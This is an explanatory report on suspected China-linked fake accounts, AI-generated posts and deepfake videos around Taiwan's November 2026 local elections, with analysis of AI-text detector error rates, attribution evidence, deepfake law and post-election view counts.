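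### Why short posts are hard to judge

Many social media posts are only a sentence or two long, which gives a detector little text to analyze. A human post that short can easily look like AI by chance, just as a fair coin can easily land heads seven times in ten tosses, though it would almost never land heads 140 times in 200.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what happens when someone sets a threshold on long texts and then applies it to short ones. They measured length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If human texts get the same average score at every length, the rate of false alarms is roughly

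1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

where n₀ is the length used to set the threshold, n is the length of the new text, and z depends on the intended rate of false alarms (1.645 for 5%). Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With a threshold set at 200 tokens and a post of 10 tokens, the square root is about 0.22, and the formula predicts that the detector will wrongly flag 36% of human posts instead of 5%. When Janga and Zhan tried this with a detector called Binoculars, it wrongly flagged 29%.

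Two other detectors had the opposite problem. Their average score for human text fell as the texts got shorter, so the old threshold produced few false alarms but made AI text harder to catch. Setting a new threshold for each length fixed the false alarms, but short texts still gave the detectors little evidence. At 10 tokens, one of them caught 3.7% of AI texts while flagging almost 5% of human ones, which is no better than guessing. Binoculars had the best result in the study, catching 59% of AI texts at 200 tokens. Janga and Zhan advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

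In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the AI texts that a detector missed were most often 14 words long, and the human texts it wrongly flagged were most often 34 words long. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that posts by writers who were probably autistic had about 25% higher odds of being flagged as AI than other posts. Janga and Zhan cite a 2026 comparison of 13 detectors in which the share of human texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, so a detector's name and a claim of "high accuracy" are of little use without a test on similar writing.

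Human readers are no more reliable. Participants in the study by Dawkins and colleagues correctly identified the source of 61% of tweets when the AI tweets came from an ordinary chatbot, and 54% when the AI had learned to imitate the platform's style.

### Judging the account instead of the post

One remedy is to combine many posts from the same account, because habits that recur in 20 posts probably aren't chance, as an odd phrase in one post may be.

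Trokhymovych and colleagues tested this on a network that Indiana University researchers had exposed in 2023, in which more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts used ChatGPT to promote dubious cryptocurrency and news sites. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* reported that the best text classifiers at the time could not separate these accounts from human ones, although their coordinated activity made them detectable. The newer detectors did only moderately well on single posts, with an AUC of about 0.72. But averaging the scores of all of an account's posts raised the best result to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97.

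This is encouraging, but the accounts were easy to detect. Researchers had found them because some of their posts revealed that a chatbot had written them, and AI has improved a lot since 2023. The test also does not show how well pooling works in Chinese. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that platforms should never use their detector to ban accounts automatically, because it can mistake real people for bots.

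Correctly identifying a post as AI-written doesn't show that AI runs the account, since a person may have pasted in a chatbot's text. It also doesn't show that the account is fake, since a retired teacher in Tainan might ask a chatbot to tidy up her complaint about bus fares. Fast, relevant replies at all hours would be better evidence of automation, though a team working in shifts could also produce them. The clearest evidence is an operator's instructions, such as the prompt left in the content farm post in February, or an AI company's records of what a customer asked for.

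### What AI images add

AI-made pictures are weaker evidence than AI-written text because ordinary Taiwanese users share so many of them. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (Weener and Chang, 2026), the study behind Dartmouth's article on the Bluebird protests, illustrates this. Weener and Chang collected 62,321 Threads posts from May 2024 to June 2025 that were in traditional characters and contained the word "bluebird", along with 21,572 images. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the posts and images, including whether an image looked real or AI-made.

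Both political camps used AI-made animals. The protesters' side used blue birds, winter deer and whales, all puns on Qingdao East Road, the street where the protests began. Their opponents used goblins and toads. The toads mocked President Lai, whose surname sounds like part of a Chinese word for toad.

Weener and Chang say they don't know whether foreign fake accounts were among those posting. The paper's published accuracy checks also cover seven features, such as whether an image was a photograph (95% correct), but not the AI label. The study therefore can't give a reliable count of genuine users who shared AI images. But more than 100,000 people joined the protests, and a pun on a Taipei street name is the sort of joke locals make. An investigator who treated every AI image as the mark of a fake account would flag many real protesters and many of their real opponents.

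An AI-generated profile picture is better evidence of deception when the account presents it as a photograph of its owner than when it is obviously not one, such as a cartoon deer. But some real people use a generated face for privacy, so the same face on a dozen accounts with different names would be stronger evidence.

The paper also describes the finding about views and reposts differently from Dartmouth's article. The article compares posts for and against the movement, while the paper compares posts against the KMT with posts against the DPP. Posts against the DPP got 28% more views, but there were about 35% more of them. If the 28% refers to total views, as it appears to, the average post against the DPP got slightly fewer views than the average post against the KMT. In that case, the figures are poor evidence that Threads' software favoured attacks on the DPP.

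### Signals of a Chinese operator

None of this helps to locate an operator. For that, investigators rely on a different set of signals, and each has an innocent explanation.

Posting during office hours suggests paid staff, but ordinary users also post from work, and a marketing agency in Taipei keeps much the same hours as one in Beijing. Public holidays are a better test. If supposedly Taiwanese accounts stopped posting during China's National Day holiday in early October, when most of Taiwan was at work, the gap would be harder to explain if the accounts were run from Taiwan.

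Simplified characters are unusual in posts by people who grew up in Taiwan, which is why the BBC and the investigators of the pro-Cheng videos both relied on them as evidence. But simplified characters are normal for people from mainland China who have married and settled in Taiwan, and for many Chinese speakers in Malaysia and Singapore. A Taiwanese user may also have copied a passage from a Chinese website.

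Mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones can be more revealing, because some simplified characters have two or more traditional equivalents and software sometimes picks the wrong one. For example, one simplified character can mean either "send out" or "hair", but Taiwan uses a different character for each. A supposed Taipei native who repeatedly writes "hair" for "send out" has probably converted the text from simplified characters. That still doesn't show where the person lives or whether anyone is paying them.

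The location that an account displays is easy to count, and most of the Threads accounts that Taiwan flagged to Meta listed China. But many Taiwanese people work or study there, so a Taiwanese account that lists China isn't necessarily fake. Users can also hide or disguise their location. A careful covert operator posing as Taiwanese probably wouldn't list China openly, so the accounts that do may belong to careless operators or to people who weren't trying to pass as Taiwanese yet.

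Names in a numbered series suggest that someone opened the accounts in bulk. According to AsiaOne, one Taiwanese government report sorted the flagged accounts into 27 clusters of similar Chinese names with different numbers. Real users often add digits when the name they want is taken, so one such name is weak evidence. Hundreds of them are good evidence of a common origin, but that origin may be a supplier that sells to many kinds of customer, as with the dating profiles of June.

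Shared servers and payments are usually stronger evidence, because they can connect accounts to a company or a person. If 40 pages that claim to be independent all pay for advertising with the same card, someone is probably managing them together, though that person may just be an advertising agent with 40 clients. Thousands of unrelated websites can also share a server through the same hosting company, and unrelated people can share an internet address through the same privacy service. The currency used is even weaker evidence. The network that Meta removed in March paid in three currencies, and a Taiwanese business with a mainland bank account could easily pay in yuan.

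The best evidence is often data that only the platform holds, such as login histories, devices, phone numbers and links to accounts it has already deleted. Meta can see if one phone in Fujian has logged in to 30 accounts every morning since June, while an outside researcher sees only what appear to be 30 different people posting opinions. Shared logins can still be innocent, because families share devices, people sell old phones and a shop may manage accounts for its customers. The larger problem is that outsiders usually can't check the platform's reasoning, as with the March network.

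### A worked example

Even an accurate tool can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because fake accounts are a small minority.

If a platform had 1,000,000 accounts, of which 2,000 were fake, a tool that caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of the real accounts would flag 1,800 fake accounts and 9,980 of the 998,000 real ones. Only about 15% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

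The investigators then look for a second signal, such as a name from a numbered series. Suppose 80% of fakes and 5% of real accounts have such a name, whether or not the tool has flagged them. The second check keeps 1,440 of the 1,800 fakes and 499 of the 9,980 real accounts.

| Invented example | Fake | Real | Share that is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 2,000 | 998,000 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by the tool | 1,800 | 9,980 | about 15% |
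| Flagged, with a numbered name | 1,440 | 499 | about 74% |

The same result follows from the odds. Initially, there is one fake for every 499 real accounts. The tool is 90 times as likely to flag a fake as a real account (90% against 1%), and a fake is 16 times as likely as a real account to have a numbered name (80% against 5%). Multiplying 1 by 90 and 16 gives 1,440 fakes for every 499 real accounts among flagged accounts with numbered names.

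About a quarter of the remaining accounts still belong to real people, and the two checks together missed 560 fakes. The example also assumes the tool has a 1% false alarm rate and a 90% success rate, which is much better than anything Janga and Zhan measured on short English texts.

The improvement to 74% assumes the two signals are independent. The tool may tend to flag newcomers who write short, bland posts, and newcomers may also be more likely to have numbered names because the simpler names are taken. If 40% of the wrongly flagged accounts had such names, 3,992 real accounts would remain, and the share of fakes would be only about 27%. Office hours and a lunch break are also closer to one signal than two, since both follow from having an office job.

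The starting group matters just as much. If investigators applied the tool to 10,000 accounts that already looked suspicious, and 2,000 of them were fake, it would flag 1,800 fakes and 80 real accounts, so about 96% of the flagged accounts would be fake. Starting with a suspicious network can therefore be far more reliable than searching a whole platform with the same tool, as long as the researchers explain how they chose the network.

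### From a fake account to the Chinese state

Being fake, being run from China and being directed by the Chinese state are separate findings, and each needs more evidence than the one before. Mei, the invented woman from Taichung with the grey cat, again serves as an example.

To show that Mei is fake, investigators need evidence that the person on the profile doesn't exist or doesn't control the account. They might find her face on other profiles under different names, or discover that 30 supposed strangers post the same sentences in the same order. A language score can help them decide where to look. At this stage, they don't need to know which country the operator is in.

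To show that someone runs Mei from China, investigators need to locate the person who controls the account now. Months of logins from the same devices in Fujian would be good evidence, particularly if company records or payments led to the same place. Investigators would have to rule out a relay that only makes the traffic look as if it comes from China, and a Chinese seller who has since handed the account to someone else. Simplified characters and activity during office hours could support the case but would not be enough on their own.

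A Chinese operator may also have a Taiwanese customer. A candidate for Taichung city council could hire a cheap marketing firm in Fujian to attack a rival, and every login would still come from China. The firm could also be working for itself, because political arguments attract clicks.

Showing that the Chinese state directs Mei therefore requires evidence of a relationship between an official body and the operator. This could be a contract, an invoice, written instructions, a reliable witness from inside the firm, or intercepted messages, though the public would rarely see intercepted messages. The evidence also has to connect that relationship to Mei. A list of the firm's state clients is not enough, because a government office may buy opinion reports from a company that runs fake accounts for somebody else. A post that repeats a line from Chinese state media is not enough either, because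 anyone can read Chinese state media.

An official can direct the firm more or less closely. The official might approve each of Mei's posts, pay for a monthly quota but leave the wording to the firm, or just let the firm know that such posts are welcome. The last would be more encouragement than direction, and it might leave no written record.

The wording of a news report can leave the kind of link to China unclear. In a December 4 headline, CNA called a group of Threads accounts "suspected China-linked", which could refer to the operators' location, their employer or their connections to an older network.

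## The last week before the vote

On November 20, eight days before the election, Reuters reported that Taiwan had flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta as part of a suspected Chinese campaign. Over the next five days, the *Times* published the Vanderbilt findings, the BBC and *The Reporter* published an investigation of deepfake videos, and news emerged of websites that misused Taiwanese scholars' names. Nobody has shown that the same people were behind all of this activity.

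### What Taiwan flagged and what Meta removed

The Reuters story, which AsiaOne carried, relies on three Taiwanese officials and internal government reports. One report covers 2,400 Threads accounts, about 74% of which listed China as their location. Around 25% gave no location and 1% listed Russia. The 27 clusters of similar names averaged about 90 accounts each. Almost all the flagged accounts were less than four months old.

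One official said the accounts often posed as ordinary Taiwanese users and at first posted about everyday interests such as fortune-telling. "Then one day", the official said, they began criticising the government and attacking candidates, and later said that the ruling party had disappointed them and they would not vote. Such messages could hurt the DPP without endorsing the KMT or China.

A second report covers about 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, most aimed at DPP politicians and policies. Some videos accused Puma Shen of bullying as a student, which he denies. The videos drew 2.35 million interactions, such as comments and shares. That averages about 1,100 per video, although a few popular ones may account for most of the total.

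A Meta spokesperson said the company had removed the flagged accounts and that its own systems had already disabled many of them. The spokesperson called them "low-quality fake accounts" and said that none had posted about election-related topics and most had no followers.

Meta and the officials agree that the accounts were fake but differ on what the accounts had done, and they may not have been describing the same ones. The official may have meant a few active accounts, perhaps from earlier cases, while most of the 2,400 never moved on from posting about fortune-telling. The accounts could also have helped a campaign without posting about it, because an account with no followers can still like other people's posts and make them look popular. Meta may have defined "election-related" too narrowly to include a complaint about food safety, but even a narrow definition would probably include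 a statement that someone will not vote.

The video accounts are harder to reconcile with Meta's statement. Reuters does not say whether they belong to the "nearly 2,700", but 2,400 plus 260 is 2,660, which fits that description. If the total includes them, Meta's "none" cannot be right for the whole list, since these accounts had spread videos about a mayoral candidate. If it doesn't, Meta may have been talking only about the other accounts. Its reported statement does not mention the videos.

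Officials serving a DPP president had reason to stress the threat, and Meta had reason to play down a problem on its own platform. Meta has better records than the officials of what the accounts posted, including posts that users or the company later deleted. But in its reported reply, it gave no opinion on who ran the accounts.

Most of the 2,400 were probably a stock of new accounts that Taiwan and Meta caught before anyone had used them for politics. It is less certain that anyone intended to. According to the government report, the batch was "likely" meant for the elections, and the accounts' age fits that, but spammers also open accounts in bulk and platforms soon delete many of them. By contrast, the 260 video accounts had an audience.

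### Why a disguised account would list China

Nearly 1,800 accounts openly listed China, which seems odd for a covert campaign. Jao points out that the network Meta reported in March connected through Taiwanese addresses instead.

Carelessness could explain the locations. Someone who opens hundreds of accounts may accept whatever location the registration produces and correct it only on the accounts that go into use. Even on those, a wrong location may not matter much, because people scrolling through Threads see a name and a post and seldom open the profile. Some of the accounts may have had nothing to do with politics. China blocks Threads, so ordinary people there are unlikely to have opened all these accounts in numbered series, but a Chinese business that sells followers could easily have done so.

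The 74% figure also depends on how officials searched. If they began with accounts that listed China and then added others with similar names, a high share was inevitable, and the report would miss well-disguised accounts. The roughly 600 accounts with no location are more like what a careful operator would set up. Their names may be their main link to the rest.

The officials told Reuters that they had not identified similar accounts on Instagram. Four days later, the Vanderbilt study described accounts that had built an audience there before turning to politics on Threads. Both statements can be correct, because the officials were describing new accounts with numbered names, while the researchers had found accounts with months of AI-made pictures. A search for the first kind would probably miss the second. For the same reason, the government's list and the study do not corroborate each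 other.

Facebook was the main channel for the disputed items, ahead of Threads, in the October count by Taiwan's National Security Bureau. Facebook's share had risen to nearly 70%, SETN reported, while the share on Threads had doubled from a lower base.

### The "noxparable" videos

BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, and *The Reporter* began with videos. According to 洪, a network linked to China had published more than 500 fake videos aimed at the DPP over the past year. Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. Since May 2025 the videos had collected tens of millions of views across several platforms, more than half of them in the four months before the election.

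President Lai, Shen and former president Tsai were among the main targets. Some videos made checkable claims, such as that Lai held an American green card and would abandon Taiwan if war broke out. The Presidential Office called this completely untrue. Others ridiculed him by dressing him in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes. The videos showed Tsai doing a popular dance and revived an old rumour that her doctorate from the London School of Economics was fake, which the school had rebutted in 2019. Some KMT candidates were portrayed more favourably. One of them, Ko Chih-en, appeared in an invented classroom fight with Shen.

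The most widely shared deepfake showed Shen as a drug user. Radio Free Asia's Mandarin service reported on November 8 that Taiwanese fact-checkers had already examined a video matching this description and confirmed that it was a deepfake. The correction was therefore available in the last week, but it may not have reached everyone who saw the video.

The watermark is good evidence that many of the videos had a common source. It would be strange on covert propaganda, because it lets anyone search for the rest of the series, and more useful to a video maker trying to build a following. It is weak evidence about the accounts that spread the videos, because it stays on a video when other people repost it.

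The evidence for a Chinese connection is that some of those accounts had links to a Chinese company called Borderless, which Taiwan's National Security Bureau had previously accused of influence operations. This is almost certainly Wubianjie, the marketing company in Qinhuangdao, whose name means "borderless". 洪's summary connects the company to spreading videos, not to producing them. A business that makes its money from clicks might have picked up popular videos that someone else had made, but that would not explain why it preferred videos against one party.

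Wubianjie was also the suspect in the June warning about fake Facebook posts. On June 15, 163 Facebook pages published 383 posts that presented old emergency announcements as breaking news, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency. The posts copied three real stories word for word, in the same order and within minutes of each other, according to SETN's *新聞幕後／境外網軍熱身佈局2026大選 資安專家揭跡象* (2026). Most of the pages' managers were in Hong Kong, Malaysia or mainland China. The expert suspected Wubianjie because the posts matched its usual methods. SETN's headline also refers to signs that the Chinese military was in charge, but neither the timing of the posts nor the managers' locations could establish that.

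The BBC's 500 videos may overlap with the 2,150 in the government report, since both sets attack the DPP and feature Shen. The two totals may also differ in whether they include copies of the same video, so adding them together would be a mistake.

AI videos were also an ordinary part of Taiwanese campaigning by then. In August the KMT introduced an AI-generated spokeswoman, who commented on the defence budget and food safety in short videos, according to the Singaporean newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*. The paper also interviewed Wei Chun-yu, a former head of the KMT's new media department. His studio used AI to make a cartoon in which a curly-haired man enters a living room with a syringe and says he needs his drugs to get through the day. The character's name is a pun on the "Yang wave", the popular term for Shen's rise in the polls, and the joke refers to Shen's past remarks on drug policy.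 Wei said his team had made the film on its own initiative to support Chiang Wan-an, and that similar animation would have cost ten times as much without AI.

The drug theme was thus already part of the domestic campaign. Wei published an obvious caricature under his own name, whereas the maker of the deepfake stayed anonymous and tried to make viewers believe they were watching Shen himself. But the deepfake's subject is not evidence of which country it came from.

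### Columns the scholars had not written

On November 25 Taiwanese media reported that security agencies had found a group of content farms and Facebook pages under names such as "WeTalk" and "自由衛隊" (roughly "Freedom Guard"). According to *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, the sites used software to copy many articles from Taiwanese media sympathetic to Beijing. The Facebook pages then shared the articles with readers in Taiwan. The sites also carried columns under the names of several dozen Taiwanese scholars and experts, who reported the misuse when they discovered it.

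SETN reported that the columns attacked the government and portrayed Taiwan's security as bleak. The operators posted during office hours and used AI and fake accounts to reach more people, but SETN did not explain in its summary what the AI did. It could have written the columns or only produced comments on them.

Stealing a real scholar's name is quicker than inventing a persona. The operators of the Instagram accounts in the Vanderbilt study needed months to win some credibility, which a professor of international relations already has after a long career. But the professor can deny writing the column, so it is easier to show that these columns were fake than that any of the AI personas were.

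The claim that Beijing was behind the column rests on Taiwan's security agencies, which attributed the sites to it, because the supposed author's denial does not identify who wrote the column. Office hours and automatic copying would fit a commercial content farm equally well, but such a farm would gain little from impersonating dozens of academics to criticise Taiwan's defences. Taiwanese journalists wrote the copied articles, so readers were seeing genuine Taiwanese opinion, selected by someone who hid the reason for selecting it.

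### Beijing, the KMT and the uses of an accusation

China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not respond when Reuters asked about the flagged accounts. Beijing's general position is that it does not interfere in Taiwan's elections. According to Radio Free Asia, Beijing says that the DPP is separatist and exploits cross-strait tensions for its own political gain. That accusation does not address any particular account. Beijing's denial is weak evidence either way, since a government would deny a covert operation whether or not it was running one.

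In February, after reports that Beijing was preparing to influence the elections, the KMT said it opposed interference by external actors. The party also rejects the label "pro-China". Its disagreement with the DPP during the campaign was more about whether the government used the fight against false information to silence its critics.

The DPP could benefit from accusations against China. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expected the party to watch for disinformation that hurt its prospects and to look for clues linking that disinformation to China. A party that has called an attack Chinese may feel less need to answer it, even if the criticism is true. For example, a fake account in Fujian might complain about cooking oil in Taiwan that really is contaminated.

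The timing also helped the DPP. The story of the 2,700 accounts appeared just over a week before the vote and came from officials who would not be named. But a warning after the election would have been useless to voters. Meta, which had no stake in a DPP victory, confirmed that the accounts were fake, so the government did not invent them. It is still unclear who controlled the accounts and how much they mattered.

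In mid-October, posters praising Shen spread across Facebook fan pages with the slogan that the "Yang wave" was unleashing its power. Chew reports that Hou Han-ting, a Taipei city councillor from the small, pro-unification New Party, replied that New Taiwan dollars and online trolls were unleashing their power. He implied that Shen's own campaign had paid for the posters. Chew presents them as a possible case of "fake support", in which a hostile operator praises a candidate to make the candidate look bad. Real admirers could also have made the posters.

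A fake film poster showed Chiang with a gun as the hero who eliminates "three evils" (Shen and two other candidates). His office filed a police report and announced on October 28 that it had neither made nor released the image. The poster could have come from an overenthusiastic supporter, an opponent who wanted him to look violent, or a foreign operator who wanted to anger both camps.

### Warnings and removals

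Taiwan's security officials tried to rebut rumours before they spread, a practice they call "事前闢謠". SETN reports that they hoped this would make the public more resistant to false stories. It works best for rumours that return at every vote. For instance, election officials could expect the claim that they use invisible ink to return, and explain in advance how they handle the ballots. The Central Election Commission also ran advertisements in November that warned voters about deepfakes.

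Early warnings can describe methods instead of particular rumours. In October an official who follows China's united front work (the Communist Party's efforts to win over people outside it) said Beijing might use deepfakes, fake accounts and targeted disinformation in the Taipei race, according to Webindia123's *China suspected of planning disinformation campaign to influence Taipei mayoral election* (2026). Deepfakes of Shen did circulate. But a voter who has heard such a warning may also dismiss a genuine video of a DPP candidate as a Chinese fake, which would help any candidate with something to hide.

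The officials also worked with Meta and other platforms through special task groups. Meta can delete an operator's accounts within hours, even if the operator is in Fujian, where Taiwanese police cannot make arrests. But without a public list of the flagged Threads accounts and the reasons for suspecting them, outsiders cannot tell whether any belonged to real people.

### A deepfake law that nobody had used

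Taiwan has had a law against election deepfakes since 2023. Eddy Yen-Ting Lin (2026) describes the procedure in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*. A candidate who appears in a suspicious recording asks the police to examine it. If they confirm it is a deepfake, the candidate can demand its removal, and the platform has two days to comply or face a fine from the election commission.

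By May 2026 the commission had received no removal requests. That count ended before the autumn campaign, so it does not cover the videos of Shen. But the press reported in late September that the law was still unused.

Part of the reason is that the law protects only candidates, prospective candidates and the parties to a recall vote, and only after the official notice of the election, which usually comes 40 to 120 days before the vote. The "noxparable" videos were already circulating in 2025, and most of that year would have fallen outside the protected period. President Lai was not a candidate in 2026, so he could not have used the law against the videos showing him in a McDonald's uniform.

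The police examination can also be inconclusive. In 2023 a video purported to show Cheng Wen-tsan, then the vice-premier, entering a hotel room with a woman, and the police said they could not conclusively establish that it was fake. The examination can also delay removal. If a deepfake appears on the Wednesday before a Saturday election and the police need a day to examine it, a platform that uses its full two days will remove it on election day.

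The law also leaves the police to decide what counts as deception and what as satire. A dispute in July over a video by Wei Chun-yu, who later made the cartoon about Shen, showed why that worries people. In the video, a voice almost identical to President Lai's introduced itself as benzopyrene, a carcinogen found in contaminated cooking oil. The video promoted a KMT protest over the government's handling of the oil scandal.

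Wei said police officers came to his home within two days and asked whether he had made the video and was willing to delete it. The police later said the officers were only verifying facts and had not asked him to remove it. The Interior Ministry said the video might involve forgery, defamation and a breach of personal data law. The Presidential Office accepted that the law protects parody but argued that this protection did not cover using someone's voice without permission. The KMT accused the government of selective enforcement and attempted censorship.

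Viewers were unlikely to think that Lai himself was speaking in a video where a carcinogen introduces itself, so it is a poor example of the deception that the deepfake law is meant to stop. The video was still online in October. Eddy Yen-Ting Lin nevertheless wants a stronger law and considers reform urgent. It is difficult to write a law that would remove the drug video of Shen quickly without also giving the police a reason to visit another satirist.

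### Prosecutions and the objections to them

Another law, the Anti-Infiltration Act of 2020, makes it a crime to campaign in a Taiwanese election on the instructions, or with the money, of a hostile foreign power. Prosecutors have to prove the instructions or the payment, and the public accounts of the 2026 networks include no such proof. In practice, prosecutors also need a suspect they can arrest.

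Some Chinese operators do rely on people in Taiwan. SETN's *中共網軍假冒《天下》總編身份行網路攻擊 2台男出租帳號認罪緩起訴* (2026) reports on two Taiwanese men who rented out accounts to Chinese hackers. The hackers posed as journalists, including the editor-in-chief of the Taiwanese magazine *CommonWealth*, and sent malicious software to a DPP legislator's assistant. The two men admitted their part, and in July they received deferred prosecution, which spares suspects a trial if they meet certain conditions. Prosecutors relied on the personal data law in this spying case, which had no connection to the elections. But it shows that an account registered to a real person in Taiwan may have a Chinese user.

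Most of the police work on the elections concerned suspects in Taiwan. Chew reports that by November 16 the police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation, and judicial authorities were investigating 145 of them further, with 193 Taiwanese suspects. Smears against candidates and their associates were the most common type. Other cases involved invented polls, false voting instructions and rumours of fraud.

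These figures are weak evidence about China's role. When reporters asked Kuo Shih-chieh, the deputy head of the National Police Agency, whether the material came from China, he said this was hard to determine because the people behind it disguised their connections. He was more definite about false posts on subjects other than the election, saying that a high proportion came from foreign internet addresses. The police can find suspects more easily in Taiwan than abroad, so the number of Taiwanese suspects doesn't show that most disinformation is domestic.

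The cases worried some people who had no sympathy for fake accounts. In *高思安》選舉假訊息查了184件 誰來確保沒有查錯人？* (2026), the columnist 高 discusses the figures for the end of October, when the police had 184 cases and had referred 112 of them, involving 153 people, to judicial authorities. He points out that people who are referred may not be indicted, and that those who are indicted may not be convicted. The announcement of the figures did not say how many referred cases prosecutors had dropped or how many had ended in a guilty verdict.

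The election law punishes people who spread rumours or falsehoods, but 高 argues that harsh criticism, sarcasm and satire are not crimes merely because they embarrass a politician. Because the police belong to the executive branch, he also asks who ensures that they apply the same standard to every party. He accepts that the police should pursue malicious fabrications and deepfakes, but he wants a public record of each stage, from complaint to final verdict, so that people can judge the quality of the cases as well as their number. That record would also help to answer the KMT's charge of selective enforcement, which case totals alone cannot settle.

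Fact-checkers face related objections about who funds them, who controls their staff and whether they choose claims to check neutrally. *Deciding What's True* (Liu, 2026), a law thesis from National Chengchi University in Taipei, examines these criticisms and the fact-checkers' increasingly close relationship with the government. Liu still credits them with professional strengths, including journalistic ethics and political sensitivity. Those strengths are most useful when voters see the fact-checkers as independent, which is harder if the government is both their partner and the subject of many claims they check.

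## The result and the counts published after the vote

The DPP won ten of the 22 mayor and magistrate posts on November 28, up from five in 2022, but lost Taipei, the race that had drawn the most attention. The KMT won 11, down from 14. The mayor of Hsinchu City, who had left the Taiwan People's Party in 2024, won again as an independent. Across Taiwan the DPP took 48.0% of the vote and the KMT 46.9%, according to Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026). The Straits Times' *Taiwan's ruling DPP concedes Taipei race, gains key cities* (2026) reports that the DPP had last won the popular vote in local elections in 2014.

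### Cities, counties and margins

The DPP took six posts from the KMT: Taichung, Chiayi City, and the counties of Hsinchu, Changhua, Yunlin and Yilan. The KMT took the islands of Penghu from the DPP and gained both posts that independents had won in 2022. The six largest municipalities split evenly.

| Municipality | Winner | Winner's share | Runner-up's share | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
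| Taipei | KMT | 53.74% | 45.69% | 8.05 |
| New Taipei | KMT | 51.21% | 48.25% | 2.96 |
| Taoyuan | KMT | 55.68% | 44.32% | 11.36 |
| Taichung | DPP | 50.68% | 48.39% | 2.29 |
| Tainan | DPP | 52.49% | 44.70% | 7.79 |
| Kaohsiung | DPP | 52.90% | 45.79% | 7.11 |

In Taipei, Chiang Wan-an kept the mayor's office for the KMT, and Puma Shen conceded less than four hours after voting ended. Wu (2026), in *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*, reports that Shen began as a long shot and campaigned on issues such as planting trees and making the city government more responsive. He lost by eight points, although some surveys in the last weeks had put him close to Chiang or slightly ahead. The Straits Times' *Taipei mayor re-elected in tight race; opponent Puma Shen concedes defeat* (2026) adds that Chiang held on to the city's older, more conservative voters.

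Beijing had also pressured Shen openly during the campaign by sanctioning him and investigating his activities. Voters could see who was behind these actions, which they could not do with an anonymous account.

Turnout was about 65% in both the six big municipalities and the other 16 cities and counties. Taipei's 72.13% was the highest of the six, according to Inquisitr's *Taipei Mayor Chiang Wan-an wins another term as Puma Shen concedes* (2026).

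The closest race was in Yunlin, a county on the west coast, where the DPP's Liu Chien-kuo beat the KMT's Chang Chia-chun by 173 votes, 49.21% to 49.16%. In Hualien, on the east coast, 357 votes separated the top two candidates. The election commission confirmed all 22 winners on December 4, but a court recount began in Hualien that day and another was due to start in Yunlin on December 7. The courts have 20 days to finish. If only the Yunlin result were overturned, the KMT would have 12 posts and the DPP nine.

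Chen Shihmin, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, told Wu that the results were a modest victory for the DPP and would help the party unite behind President Lai in 2028. Chew (2026) wrote in *DPP’s Puma Shen fails to win Taipei, but makes waves* that losing Taichung complicated the KMT's choice of presidential candidate.

### Doublethink Lab's 25 million views

On December 4, six days after the vote, Doublethink Lab reported that suspected China-linked accounts on Threads had targeted the elections with thousands of posts. According to CNA, most of the accounts criticised the DPP, and posts from 100 of them had drawn more than 25 million views. Shen, the lab's former chair, had already lost, so the count could no longer win him votes. His supporters might still use it to explain the defeat.

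The 100 accounts were only part of the set, and the total can't be worked out from "thousands of posts". For example, 4,000 posts could come from 200 accounts posting 20 times each, which would look like a small team trying to build an audience, or from 2,000 accounts posting twice each, which would look like a spammer's stock of throwaway accounts.

The count adds to the evidence about the accounts' reach but not to the evidence that software ran them, because none of these figures measures the use of AI.

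The word "suspected" also makes the attribution tentative. The attribution's reliability depends on how the lab chose the accounts, because hostility to the DPP is weak evidence of a Chinese operator when nearly half of the voters had just chosen the KMT.

These accounts likely include some from the November study by Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab, but the overlap is not certain. The same lab studied the same platform before the same election, and both sets include accounts that attacked the DPP. But the November study also covered Instagram and accounts that pretended to support the DPP, and it relied on Vanderbilt's language tool. The lab may have found the accounts in the December count another way.

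The overlap matters because two findings from one lab can look like independent confirmation. If the December set includes the November accounts, the views are a new measurement of a campaign the lab had already reported. Even if the sets share no accounts, the same analysts may have made the same assumptions about what a Chinese account looks like. Comparing the account names would show whether the sets overlap, but only other researchers could test those assumptions independently.

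### What a view counts

A view on Threads is roughly one appearance of a post on someone's screen. The person doesn't have to tap the post, read to the end or believe it, and may see it more than once. The viewer could be a schoolchild in Tainan, a reader in Malaysia or another fake account.

The 25 million views include repeat views by the same people, since Taiwan has fewer than 25 million people. They might have come from a million people who each saw 25 of the posts, which would be a worrying amount of exposure for those people. If they came from five million people who each saw five posts over several weeks, those people might remember none of them.

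If six million people in Taiwan use Threads, roughly what the Reuters Institute's survey would suggest, and each sees 50 posts a day, they would see 18 billion posts in two months. The 25 million views would be about one in 720 of those, although the share would probably be much larger for people who follow politics.

The 25 million views average 250,000 for each of the 100 accounts, but a typical account may have had far fewer. If five accounts had four million views each, the other 95 would average about 53,000. Views on social media are often this uneven because the software shows a post to more people when its first viewers react to it, so one successful post can bring in more views than months of ordinary ones.

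An uneven spread would make the total depend heavily on a few accounts. If one of the five large accounts turned out to belong to a real Taiwanese critic of the DPP, removing it would cut the total by four million, while removing a small account would hardly change it. Researchers would therefore need to check the largest accounts most carefully. These are also the most likely to belong to real people, since a witty local critic can easily attract an audience and most fake accounts do not.

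How the lab chose the 100 accounts also affects the average. If they were the most-viewed accounts, the rest would add little to the total, and the average for the whole set would be well below 250,000. If the lab picked them at random, the total for all the accounts would be higher than 25 million.

### "Blue Sky" and the 641 accounts

Taiwan AI Labs also published a report on December 4 about short videos and information manipulation in the local elections. Its partner was the German Institute Taipei, Germany's representative office in Taiwan. The report traced a smear campaign around an anonymous website, "Blue Sky 1010", which attacked particular candidates, including Shen.

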